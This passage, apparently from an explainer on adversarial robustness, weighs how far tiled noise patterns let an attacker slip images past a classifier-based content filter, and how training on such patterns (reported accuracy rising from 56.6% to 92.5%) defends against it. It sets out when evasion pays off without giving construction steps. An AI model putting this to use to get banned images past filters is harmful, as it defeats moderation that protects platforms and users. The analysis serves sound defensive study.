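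The same tiled noise is a corruption if a faulty camera adds it and an attack if someone adds it to get past a filter. The network's output is the same in both cases, so what the noise is called doesn't affect whether the network is robust. The distinction does matter for judging the threat, which is limited in several ways.

An attacker can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives, and a wrong label may not be enough. If a filter blocks every kind of gun, a picture whose label changes from "rifle" to "assault rifle" is still blocked. Many pictures also keep their label under almost any pattern, and without feedback the attacker doesn't know which ones. At a success rate of 40%, a spammer uploading 1,000 banned pictures would get about 400 wrong labels, which could be worthwhile, but someone who needs one particular picture to get through has worse than even odds.

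The attacker must also control the pixel values that reach the network, and someone with that much control often has other options. If any picture will do, submitting one that the network already gets wrong is easier. Tiled noise is most useful when the picture has to stay recognisable, the attacker has many pictures to send, and repeated queries would be expensive or attract attention.

A defender who expects tiles can train the classifier on them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on pictures with their six distortions, and its accuracy at the strongest checkerboard level rose from 56.6% to 92.5%. The same approach would probably weaken the 2019 attack considerably, although an attacker could switch to stripes or another pattern that the training left out.
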